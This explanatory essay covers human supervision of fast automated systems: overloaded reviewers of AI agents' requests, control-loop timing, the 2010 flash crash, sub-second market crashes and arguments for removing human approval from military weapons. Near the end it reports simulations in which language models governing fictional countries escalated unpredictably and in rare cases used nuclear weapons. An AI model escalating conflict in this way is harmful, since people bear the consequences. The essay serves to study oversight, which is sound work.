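Suppose an automated system sends one reviewer 40 requests an hour, and each takes 2 minutes to review properly. The reviewer can finish only 30 an hour, so the backlog grows by 10 an hour. At the end of an eight-hour day, 80 requests are waiting, and the last of them has about 2 hours and 40 minutes of work ahead of it.

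The reviewer can respond to this in several ways. To compare them, assume that 16 of the day's 320 requests contain a dangerous fault, and that each minute of review halves the chance of missing it. A two-minute review then misses a quarter of the faults.

| What the reviewer does | Faults approved in the day | Requests left waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Spends 2 minutes on each request, in order | 3 | 80 |
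| Spends 80 seconds on each request | About 6 | Few |
| Spends 2 minutes on three in four, picked at random, and approves the rest unread | 7 | Few |
| Spends 2 minutes on the riskiest three in four and approves the rest unread | About 5 | Few |
| Approves everything unread | 16 | None |

The fourth row assumes that the reviewer recognises risk well enough that only one of the 16 faults is among the unread requests. In the first row, about four more faults sit in the backlog, where they can do no harm until somebody approves them. In the last row, the only human control left is reviewing actions after they happen, if somebody reads the records.

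The order of the rows depends on the assumptions. Naito points out that before judging an AI's output, a reviewer has to work out what kind of statement it is, such as a fact, an inference or an opinion. If this step takes the first 30 seconds of every review and catches no faults, hurrying lets through 9 faults and random sampling about 8, so sampling becomes the better choice.

Hurrying also has to go further than one might expect. At 90 seconds each, the reviewer could in theory finish exactly 40 requests an hour. But if requests arrive at random moments, the reviewer is sometimes idle and can never make up the lost time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula from queueing theory for the average wait before a review begins:

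average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

Here m is the average review time, ρ (rho) is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy, and c measures how much review times vary. If every review takes equally long, c is zero. In that case, the average wait is 1 minute when reviews take 60 seconds, about 5 minutes when they take 80, and 12 minutes when they take 85. At 90 seconds, ρ is 1 and the wait grows without limit. A reviewer who looks only slightly busier than usual may therefore already be responding far too late.

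The c² in the formula matters because a missed fault can later take the same people hours to repair. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's worked examples, AI drafts cut the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, including repairs. Tasks still waited longer than without AI, unless the team was already busy more than about three quarters of the time.

Bartolucci and Vivo also find that a sensible reviewer under pressure would check fewer drafts and spend less time on each, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In one of their calculations, as risky drafts become more common and the queue gets longer, the reviewer raises the level of risk that justifies a check from about 11 per cent to about 33 per cent. Scrutiny therefore falls when there is more to find, even though the reviewer is neither lazy nor overconfident.

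That is a theoretical result, but evidence from patent offices is consistent with it. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

A second reviewer would clear the queue in this example, but the relief is temporary if requests keep growing. Naito calculates that when the workload grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the review capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the workload by 95 per cent postpones it by 11.4 years. Limiting the growth itself achieves more. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, which restrains growth in papers per author but not in the number of authors.

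An organisation that runs its own automated system has the easier option of slowing it down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation has to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The framework also suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules, as in the fourth row of the table, but with the actions sorted in advance.

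### Fast loops inside slow ones

Despite these problems, engineers often put a fast controller under a slow one on purpose, an arrangement called cascade control. In a tank of liquid heated by steam, for example, an outer controller measures the liquid's temperature, which changes slowly, and sets a target for the steam flow. An inner controller measures the flow and moves the valve to meet that target. The outer loop affects the valve only by setting the inner loop's target, as in the standard layout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cascade and Feedforward Control Schemes* (2006).

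If the steam pressure drops, the inner controller opens the valve further before the liquid cools. Control Global's *Checklist for Cascade Control* describes this as a main benefit of an inner flow loop, since it deals with pressure disturbances before they reach the outer loop.

The inner loop must be faster than the outer loop. Washington University in St. Louis' *Five Rules* recommends that it respond at least five times faster, or the two will interfere with each other. APMonitor's *Quiz on Feedforward and Cascade Control* accepts a factor of three, though both figures are rules of thumb. If the speeds are too close, the outer controller reacts to a half-finished correction and changes the target before the inner controller has reached the last one. NPTEL's *Cascade Control* notes that the arrangement has little or no advantage unless the inner process is significantly faster.

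A person can act as the outer controller and supervise a much faster machine, but only if the inner loop is pursuing the right target. Flach and colleagues describe how this fails among people. Many American fast-food chains clean their floors with enzymatic products that need cold water, because hot water deactivates the enzymes. In one set of studies, 62 per cent of the employees who used these products reported mopping with warm or hot water, which most people assume cleans better. They were trying to do the job well, and managers seldom heard about individual slips, so nobody corrected the practice. Researchers discovered it by accident during a project on slip-resistant shoes.

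Errors that build up between the outer controller's corrections also have to stay within bounds. Suppose someone checks the tank's temperature every 10 minutes and a fully open valve heats the liquid by at most 1 degree a minute. However badly the inner controller behaves, the liquid can be at most 10 degrees too hot at the next check. The size of the valve guarantees this limit, so the supervisor doesn't have to trust the controller. Knight's Power Peg function lost a similar bound when the firm moved its share counter.

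Finally, it must be possible to undo the harm, or at least tolerate it. A tank that is 10 degrees too hot can cool down again, but if it holds a vaccine that 10 degrees is enough to spoil, the next correction comes too late. Meadows warns that in a system with a threshold beyond which damage is irreversible, delays lead to overshoot and collapse instead of oscillation.

If these conditions hold, slowness in the outer loop can even be useful. Wiener observed that in chess, choosing a strategy requires a much longer record of play than choosing a move, and judging what makes a strategy good requires a longer record still. A supervisor who has to decide whether a trading program is pursuing the right goal may need weeks of results, and reacting faster wouldn't help. Military commanders similarly set the objectives and leave field officers to choose the actions, an example Flach and colleagues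 also use.

### Comparing the delay with the window

Engineers who design chemical plants routinely calculate the intervention window, which they call the process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it with a simple formula:

process safety time = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change

One of their examples is a gas compressor whose outlet normally runs at 62°C. The alarm sounds at 80°C, 40 degrees below the equipment's limit of 120°C. If the temperature rose by 2 degrees a minute, the operator would have 20 minutes to respond. At 8 degrees a minute, the operator would have 5. Setting the alarm at 70°C would give the operator a quarter more time in either case, but it would also cause more false alarms because 70°C is closer to the normal temperature.

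Akintoye and Harrow cite industry guidance that a safety alarm should leave the operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond. An operator needs far longer than a driver needs to brake, partly because the cause of a fault in a chemical plant is seldom as obvious as stationary traffic. They simulated faults in the compressor's temperature, the pressure in a distillation column and the level of liquid at its base. All three left far less time than the guidance requires, so the alarms could not count as protection. These changes are slow enough for a person to watch, but the operator would probably still have responded too late.

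To act reliably, people need more than the minimum time an action takes. The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones in its guidance on fires. An action is feasible if a demonstration shows that staff can diagnose the problem and carry out the action in the time available. It is reliable only if there is also extra time for what a demonstration leaves out, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke or a first attempt that goes wrong. When staff have several hours, the NRC expects a simple justification to be enough. When they have tens of minutes at most, it expects a much more rigorous analysis and accepts that it may be impossible to show that the action is reliable.

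Operators can fail for reasons unrelated to time. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that designers typically assume an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. A long response window makes human control possible, but a plant that can't accept that failure rate needs another layer of protection. According to GlobalSpec, a US nuclear standard uses time criteria to decide whether an action may be left to an operator or must be automatic.

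The same comparison applies to the AI agent and its wrong orders. Suppose its owner can afford to lose $10,000. If the agent loses $10 every 2 seconds, the window is about 33 minutes. If the loss starts at $10 and doubles every 90 seconds, the window is d × log₂(10,000/10), or about 15 minutes. A supervisor who needs 90 seconds to respond can stop either loss with time to spare, but one who needs 20 minutes can stop only the steady loss in time.

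By the same formulas, if each wrong order cost $1 instead of $10, the steady loss would take more than five and a half hours to reach the limit. Starting the doubling loss at $1 would add only 5 minutes to its window. To widen that window substantially, the owner has to slow the growth. If the loss doubled every 15 minutes instead of every 90 seconds, the window would be about two and a half hours.

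The number of actions per second doesn't by itself determine whether a person is in control. It matters because it affects how long people have to respond, which also depends on how much damage each action can do, whether the damage multiplies and whether anyone can reverse it. A bank's software might send a thousand payments a second and still leave staff a full day to respond, if the bank holds the money overnight and can cancel the whole batch.

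## Flash crashes and fast systems that react to one another

A firm can estimate how much damage its own program might do in a minute and set limits accordingly. The estimate is much less reliable when the program constantly reacts to other firms' programs. Even if every firm sets sensible limits, the programs can together form a loop that nobody designed or supervises.

Suppose one firm's program limits losses by selling 1,000 shares for every 1 per cent the price falls. A second firm's program buys from anyone who wants to sell, and the price normally falls by 1 per cent for every 2,000 shares sold. Bad news then lowers the price by 1 per cent. The first program sells 1,000 shares, which lowers the price by another 0.5 per cent, so it sells 500 more, and so on. Each fall is smaller than the last, and together they total about 2 per cent.

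Now suppose the second firm has made its program more cautious, so that after every fall it halves the number of shares it will buy at each price. The first program's initial sale lowers the price by 1 per cent, its second by 2 per cent and its third by 8 per cent. At ten reactions a second, the three sales take less than a third of a second. Neither owner would find a fault in their own program, because both programs are following their instructions.

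### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

A flash crash is a steep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes or seconds. In the best-known case, on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 9 per cent and recovered most of the sudden drop the same afternoon.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, and the SEC jointly produced the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that lets people bet on, or insure against, movements in the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was worth roughly $55,000. People also traded the index through SPY, a fund whose shares follow it.

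Investors were already nervous about European government debt that day. By early afternoon, orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the report. A market with few such orders has low liquidity, so even a modest sale can move the price a long way.

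| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | Investors, arbitrageurs and high-frequency traders absorb the first sales; the high-frequency traders build up about 3,300 contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of these; E-minis and SPY each fall about 3 per cent |
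| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but keep only about 200 more than they started with; the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 per cent of the morning's level; the exchange's computers pause trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices steady and then rise |
| 2:51 | The sell program stops |
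| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back at its earlier price |

The fund company wanted to protect shares it already owned against a fall. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This rule is reasonable if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and rarely hold anything for long, were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to one another. Their trades raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts.

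A simple model shows how this could speed up the selling. Suppose other trading runs at a steady B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute. The total volume V in minute t is then:

V(t) = B + 0.09 × k × V(t−1)

If k is 1, the program raises the volume by about a tenth. If k is 5, the volume settles at about 1.8 times B, and the program sells 1.8 times as fast as it would at volume B, although no new investor has arrived. If k is more than about 11, the volume and the selling keep growing. The real market was much less regular than this, but the regulators found that the program sold faster as volume rose, arguably before investors had absorbed its earlier orders.

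Arbitrageurs then spread the fall to other markets through the same kind of trading that normally keeps prices in line. They make money from price differences, so when E-minis became cheap, they bought them and sold SPY or the underlying shares.

Most of this happened slowly enough for a person to act. The program ran for 13 minutes before the pause. Within the previous year, the fund company had made a sale of similar size over five hours by combining automated and manual orders. That sale averaged about 250 contracts a minute, compared with nearly 4,000 a minute on 6 May. Someone who places part of an order by hand has to keep looking at the price, but the program's instructions on 6 May did not take price into account.

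### What people did when their systems stopped

A rule the exchange had set in advance triggered the pause at 2:45:28. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place, and the exchange then reopened with an auction. Five seconds was too short for anyone to diagnose the crash, but it gave buyers and their trading programs time to place new orders before selling resumed.

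The E-mini recovered, but many individual shares and funds kept falling. According to FOW, some trading firms' systems had shut down automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. They asked whether the prices were real or a data error, how much their firms had lost, how close they were to their limits and whether their systems could handle the volume. Prices were falling across so many kinds of securities that some staff feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

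Some firms carried on, while others offered worse prices, traded less or stopped bidding. Some went back to trading by hand, but their staff could handle only a few securities at a time. Olsen and Goodrich's robot operators were limited in the same way, but their robots generally needed help at different times, whereas the securities all needed attention at once.

With so few buyers left, some sell orders reached "stub quotes", absurd prices that market makers had posted only because they had to quote something. A few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. But over 98 per cent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold at prices within 10 per cent of the 2:40 level.

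After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled trades made at prices more than 60 per cent away from pre-crash levels. This retrospective review worked for people who had sold at a penny, because their trades could still be reversed. Investors who had sold at half price got nothing back. The prospect of cancellations also did some harm during the crash. A firm that bought a share cheaply and immediately resold it could later find that only one of the two trades stood, and trading firms' staff gave this as one reason they held back from trading.

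Much of the human control that afternoon fits the definition of opportunistic intervention. Staff responded to alarming prices without knowing what had caused them, and nobody had a plan for the market as a whole. The description fits individual firms less well, because many had decided beforehand when their systems should stop, and a person then checked whether it was safe to continue. Knight Capital lacked roughly these safeguards two years later. But when a firm stops trading to protect itself, the market also loses a buyer. One firm doing this has little effect, but on 6 May many did it within minutes.

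### The fastest traders behaved as usual

Many people suspected that high-frequency traders had caused the crash by changing their behaviour or leaving the market. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested this in *The Flash Crash*, using confidential records that identified the buying and selling accounts in every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May.

Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded in the three days before the crash. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded at least 10 contracts on one of those days, ended the days with average net holdings of no more than 5 per cent of its daily volume, and stayed close to that level minute by minute. They called the 16 most active intermediaries "High Frequency Traders" and the others "Market Makers". Because they used only those three days, an account that behaved differently on 6 May stayed in its group.

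They then examined how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second:

Δy(t) = α + φ·Δy(t−1) + δ·y(t−1) + β₀·Δp(t) + β₁·Δp(t−1) + … + β₂₀·Δp(t−20)

Here y is the number of contracts the group holds, p is the price and Δ means the change over one second. A negative δ means the group tends to sell off what it has accumulated. A positive β₀ means the group buys in the same second as the price rises and sells in the same second as the price falls.

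On the three ordinary days, β₀ was positive for the High Frequency Traders and negative for the Market Makers, who bought as prices fell, like traditional dealers. As prices fell on 6 May, the Market Makers' pattern changed significantly, but the High Frequency Traders' did not.

The limits on their holdings didn't change either. The High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the Market Makers no more than 1,500. In the minutes before the pause, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought. The two groups could hold only a fraction of the difference. Other traders bought most of it, and they were probably selling shares or SPY at the same time.

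This finding indicates that the fastest traders didn't panic, but they may still have made the crash worse. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts while the price was falling steeply, whereas the Market Makers kept theirs until afterwards. An alarm for unusual behaviour probably wouldn't have alerted someone supervising one of these programs, because the program kept its usual trading pattern while market conditions were abnormal.

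Kirilenko and colleagues had records of completed trades but not of cancelled orders, so they could not see the fastest programs withdrawing offers to buy. They describe how holdings and prices moved together, without claiming that one caused the other. Their paper is also not fully independent support for the official report, because the report's account of the E-mini relied partly on an early version of the paper.

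### Rival accounts of the cause

Nanex, a company that sells market data, rejected the official explanation. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) summarise its case in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. Nanex blamed a flood of price quotes that delayed the New York Stock Exchange's data feed, along with bad news from Greece and sales of E-minis. It argued that the fund's program never pushed the price down, because it waited for buyers to come to its price, and that the program did most of its selling after the market had reached bottom.

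The last point is consistent with the official timeline. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 while prices were recovering. Even before the pause, it accounted for less than half of long-term sellers' net sales of roughly 80,000 contracts. The claim about waiting for buyers is weaker, because Kirilenko and colleagues cite a finding by Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. The regulators also looked at the data delays and did not think they were the main cause.

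Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue in *The flash crash* that arbitrage between markets broke down. Arbitrageurs normally connect someone selling E-minis with buyers of SPY and of the underlying shares. Without that connection, the seller has only the buyers of E-minis, and the E-mini price drops much further. As evidence, Yueshen reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices of the same shares drifted apart across exchanges just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

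On this account, the fund contributed to the crash and also lost money because of it. When the price gap was widest, sellers were offering E-minis for over 1 per cent less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the breakdown cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or about 2 to 6 per cent of the value of its sale.

They call their evidence suggestive, and it comes from a single day. It is also hard to reconcile with the official account, in which arbitrageurs spread the fall from E-minis to shares, unless arbitrage worked at first and then failed. The argument matters for supervision because Yueshen thinks widening price gaps might give three to ten minutes' warning. That would be enough time for a person to halt a large sale, though one crash cannot show how often such warnings would be false.

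Other researchers have pointed to signs that dealers were trading with better-informed sellers in the hours before the crash, and INSEAD Knowledge lists a technical glitch and one fraudulent trader among the causes still suspected. Yueshen writes that nobody yet understands the true cause. But the official account and Menkveld and Yueshen's agree that sellers ran out of buyers.

### Crashes that last less than 1.5 seconds

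Traders had several minutes to react on 6 May, but much smaller crashes happen too quickly for anyone to see. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) reports 18,520 crashes and upward spikes in US share prices from 2006 to 2011, roughly a dozen or more per trading day. In each one, a price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within 1.5 seconds. An earlier version of the paper appeared in 2012 as *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*.

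Their boldest claim, in the earlier version, was that markets behave differently on timescales shorter than about a second. The sizes of events lasting longer than that followed a power law, in which each doubling in size makes events rarer by the same factor. The pattern broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues concluded that people help to set prices on timescales longer than these thresholds, while machines alone set them on shorter ones.

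They explained the difference with a model of crowding. Each of N traders, human or machine, watches the last m price movements, up or down, and picks a strategy for responding to them. The model has 2^(m+1) strategies. A program that must act within milliseconds has to be simple, so it can use only a few past movements. With m = 3 there are 16 strategies, and if 100 programs share them, about six use each one and tend to buy or sell together. With m = 9 there are 1,024 strategies, so few of 100 traders would pick the same one.

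In the crowded case, price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders, N, but in the uncrowded case they grow only in proportion to the square root of N. A hundred times as many traders would produce swings a hundred times as large in the crowded case and ten times as large in the uncrowded one. Speed is dangerous in this model because it makes programs alike. Adding programs with random strategies reduces the swings by up to about 30 per cent, and adding programs that do the opposite of the popular strategies reduces them about tenfold.

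The data do not show who was trading, so they do not test this explanation directly. Human reaction times fit the change in the pattern well, but other causes might too. Johnson and colleagues say that ruling these out may require knowing the identity of the trades and how each exchange works.

Golub and colleagues supplied some of those exchange details in their reply to the earlier version. They examined 5,140 of these events from four especially volatile months and traced most of them to a US market rule and a type of order it allows. The rule requires traders to respect the best price displayed at each exchange, but not the slightly worse prices behind it. An intermarket sweep order lets a trader fill one exchange's waiting orders at successively worse prices, after sending enough orders to the other exchanges to cover the best-priced orders there.

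Suppose buyers at exchange A bid $50.00 for 100 shares, $49.50 for the next 100 and $49.00 for 100 more. At exchange B, they bid $50.00 for 100 shares and $49.99 for another 1,000. A trader in a hurry to sell 400 shares can sell 100 at B and the other 300 at A. The price at A drops by 2 per cent, although buyers at B would have taken all 300 of those shares at $49.99.

Golub and colleagues attribute 68 per cent of the events to sweeps of this kind and 5 per cent to orders that an exchange forwarded automatically, while 28 per cent fitted neither description. In one case in October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell by 1.6 per cent in under 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. The last 57 of the 58 trades in the fall came from sweep orders.

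Johnson and colleagues had thought a faulty rule unlikely because upward spikes were as common as crashes, whereas a rule restricting selling, for example, would affect only one direction. That argument doesn't rule out sweep orders, which traders use both to buy and to sell. The reply also has weaknesses. The four months it covers were among the most turbulent of the period, and an order's label doesn't show why the trader was in a hurry, so a program reacting to other programs could have sent it. Still, if one large sweep is enough to empty an exchange's order book, many of these events don't require programs to interact.

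Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, looked for the same kind of event in newer data on 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two years. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, when speculators were forcing up the prices of several shares, and 444 of that day's 492 events were in American Airlines.

The gap between the best buying and selling prices, which widens when liquidity is low, usually began to widen before an event. The largest price jumps also tended to follow unusually light trading. Many events came just after the market opened at 9:30 a.m. or closed at 4 p.m., when traders cancel many waiting orders. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that a brief shortage of orders is the main cause, and that it matters little whether a person or a program cancels the orders or makes the trade that triggers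 the jump. They did not have the full list of waiting orders, so they don't rule out other causes.

They also found similar patterns in 2007–08, 2014 and 2021, although algorithms took over most of the remaining human trading over that period. This is only weak evidence against a separate machine regime, since people were already too slow in 2007 to take part in sub-second events. The shortage of orders before the events is better evidence, because crowding alone would not explain it.

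Whichever explanation is right, no human supervisor could have stepped in, because the events that Golub and colleagues studied lasted 413 milliseconds on average. That is less time than a chess grandmaster needs to notice checkmate.

### Speed, similarity or thin liquidity

Thin liquidity was probably the main cause of both the 6 May crash and the sub-second events. The best evidence from 6 May is the recovery. After the five-second pause, the same programs kept trading at the same speed, and the fund's program sold more contracts than it had before. Prices rose anyway because buyers had come back. One recovery can't prove that the pause brought them back, but it does show that neither fast trading nor the fund's selling was enough to keep prices falling.

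Speed worsened the shortage of buyers in two separate ways. First, the fund tried to sell in about 20 minutes what it had once sold in five hours. A person placing orders by telephone could have made the same mistake, and a slower sale would have needed fewer buyers at once. Second, programs then passed contracts around and withdrew their offers within seconds, faster than people can. Slower reactions would have given the remaining buyers more time to appear.

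Similarity mattered on 6 May mainly because most firms' systems, despite their different trading strategies, were built to stop or hold back as a precaution when prices fell sharply. Programs can also act alike because they rely on the same information. In 2013, someone hacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, and another flash crash followed.

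Later crashes have not settled how much each factor contributes. On 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds swung sharply and then reversed. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* (Svetlova, 2022) reports that the official investigation found no single clear cause, even with records of individual firms' trades. Sterling had a flash crash in October 2016, and several more followed in other markets in 2019.

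### Programs that find their own strategies

The trading programs of 2010 mostly followed rules that people had written. Ekaterina Svetlova, a researcher in finance and technology, argues that machine learning could make similarity a bigger problem, because programs that use it learn their own trading strategies from data. If a few companies supply most of the models and data, many firms' programs may arrive at similar strategies without their owners knowing. When she wrote, machine learning still drove only a minor share of trading.

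She relies mostly on argument and example. She quotes Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, who blamed the fall of 12 to 13 per cent in the main share indices on 16 March 2020 on AI models losing money at the same time. He compared it with August 2007, when several funds that traded by computer model suffered severe losses together. But investors also had good reason to sell in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread and economies closed, so the size of the fall is weak evidence that the models caused it. The August 2007 losses are a better precedent for similar strategies failing together, and they did not require machine learning.

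Svetlova also describes what might happen if the people supervising such programs no longer understood the market and so stopped trading. The programs could treat the lack of buyers as a sign of pessimism and sell at still lower prices. She quotes a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that worried users might all "pull their 'kill switches'" at once. They might then wait for other firms to return before switching their own programs back on. A rehearsed rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards would have saved Knight Capital a great deal of money, but if every firm followed it in the same minute, hardly any buyers would be left.

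## Military competition and the pressure to remove human delay

Military planners often treat the time a person needs to approve an action as a weakness, even when it is also a safeguard. They do so because each side expects the other to exploit any hesitation, and nothing can pause opposing armies at once the way an exchange can pause competing trading firms.

### Boyd on tempo and orientation

John Boyd set out his theory in briefing slides, which editors later collected as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. In one slide, reproduced in Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), he advises operating "at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better yet, getting inside their cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

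Suppose a commander sees tanks heading for a bridge and sends the reserves there. By the time they arrive, the tanks have crossed somewhere else. The commander sends new orders, which are also out of date on arrival. As with the hotel shower, each correction comes too late, but here an enemy is changing the conditions. After a few rounds the commander no longer knows what is going on, and Boyd thought this confusion mattered more than the lost minutes. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* quotes a 1987 briefing in which he described his aim as enmeshing the enemy in uncertainty, doubt and mistrust until they could not cope with events.

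Boyd therefore gave orientation the most weight. In his 1995 sketch of the loop, described in Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean*, orientation sits at the centre. Culture, experience and new information shape it, and it guides observation and action directly. An experienced crew that already understands the situation can act without stopping to deliberate.

Boyd was also sceptical of trying to gain speed through equipment. His 1987 briefing *Organic Design for Command and Control* (2026 edition) lists failures such as the evacuation of Saigon and the attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980. He complained that the institutional response was more sensors, communications and computers. INFORMS (2010), a society for operations researchers, warns that people often reduce his work to the slogan that the shorter loop always wins. If a machine has misread the situation,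 a shorter loop only makes its mistakes happen sooner.

### The hyperwar argument

John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, took the case for speed much further in a 2017 article called "On Hyperwar". C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) describes its scenes of autonomous swarms that find and attack weak points without waiting for people. Four years later, *AI Will Change War* (2021) defined hyperwar as conflict so automated that it collapses the cycle of decision and action. The argument has four premises:

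1. Automation will cut the time for a full cycle to almost nothing.
2. The side with the faster cycle wins.
3. A person who has to decide or approve slows the cycle down.
4. Armed forces will do what they must to win.

Husain and Allen conclude that human decisions will all but disappear from the vast majority of the processes involved in waging war. According to a summary by the research company NSI, Allen told defence staff at a session in December 2021 that moving quickly through the loop should be critical to American strategy.

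The conclusion follows only if the second premise holds for most military decisions. If speed decides only some kinds of fight, armies have a reason to remove people from the decisions in those fights and keep them involved in other decisions.

### When both sides delegate

The fourth premise depends on what the other side does. Suppose two rival states each choose whether to require human approval for every use of force or delegate the decision to their weapons. If both require approval, each gets 0. If only one delegates, it gains 3 from its speed and its slower rival loses 5. Any state that delegates also expects to lose 1 through its own machines' mistakes. If both delegate, neither is faster, and each expects to lose another 2 because one side's machines may trigger the other's.

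| | B keeps approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: 2 |
| **A delegates** | A: 2, B: −5 | A: −3, B: −3 |

Whatever B does, A is better off delegating, since 2 beats 0 and −3 beats −5. B faces the same choice, so both delegate and get −3, although both would prefer 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and neither state has to be aggressive or confused to end up in it. Some senior American defence leaders already reason this way, saying that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

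The numbers are invented, but the result depends only on two comparisons. Let s be the gain from being the only fast side, L the loss from being the only slow side, a the harm from mistakes by a state's own machines, and w the extra harm when both sides' machines interact. If the other side holds back, a state does better by delegating when s is greater than a. If the other side delegates, the state does better by delegating too when L is greater than a + w.

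| | L greater than a + w | L less than a + w |
|---|---|---|
| **s greater than a** | Both delegate | One delegates and the other holds back |
| **s less than a** | Both delegate, or neither does | Neither delegates |

Suppose both sides hide and disperse their forces so well that a fast first strike achieves little, and s falls from 3 to 0.5. A state that delegates alone now gets −0.5, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual delegation is also stable, because a state that is the only slow side still loses 5. Each state's choice then depends on how much it trusts the other. With these numbers, a state should keep human approval only if it thinks the chance that its rival has delegated is below 20 per cent.

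That requires a lot of trust, because a drone that waits for approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. A state can also reduce L on its own, for example by protecting its forces so that they survive a late response. If L falls from 5 to 3.2, the state can keep human approval even if it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its rival has delegated.

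Even with the payoffs in the first table, restraint can hold if the game is repeated and each side threatens to answer a violation by delegating permanently. Each side must then value the next round at least 40 per cent as much as the current one, or 83 per cent if violations go unnoticed for five rounds. A short war might end before a second round, in which case the threat would have no force.

### Flash war

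The hardest quantity to estimate is w. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons, calls the event behind it a "flash war". In *Army of None* (2018) he compares it with a flash crash. In a hypothetical case, two navies patrol a disputed strait with autonomous boats, each programmed to defend itself. One boat misreads a sharp turn as an attack and fires. The other fires back, and nearby boats on both sides classify each other as hostile. By the time anyone at headquarters understands the first shot, both governments have losses to explain and evidence that the other side attacked them.

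The military case is in some ways worse than the market case. Each side keeps its programs secret, so nobody can test beforehand how they will interact, and each has reason to provoke the other's machines into mistakes. There is no exchange to impose a five-second pause, and nobody can undo a sinking the next day as an exchange can cancel trades. But boats and missiles still take minutes or hours to cover distances that a trading order crosses in milliseconds, and governments can decide that a skirmish between machines isn't worth a war. Scharre's worry rests on an analogy with markets, and no known military case supports it.

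*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame run by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Players acted for the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas in a fictional future crisis in East Asia, with autonomous systems on both sides. To signal resolve, they changed how much autonomy their systems had, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Because this was a single game and its designers decided how the machines would behave, it can show that such escalation is conceivable, but not how likely it is. The signalling is still worrying, because it gives players a reason to hand control to machines in a crisis, when restraint matters most.

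*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations without human players. In each simulation, eight copies of a language model each governed a fictional country for 14 simulated days, choosing from a fixed list of actions. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The simulations tested the models' judgement, not the effect of speed, and the models are now several generations old.

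### Defences that have seconds to fire

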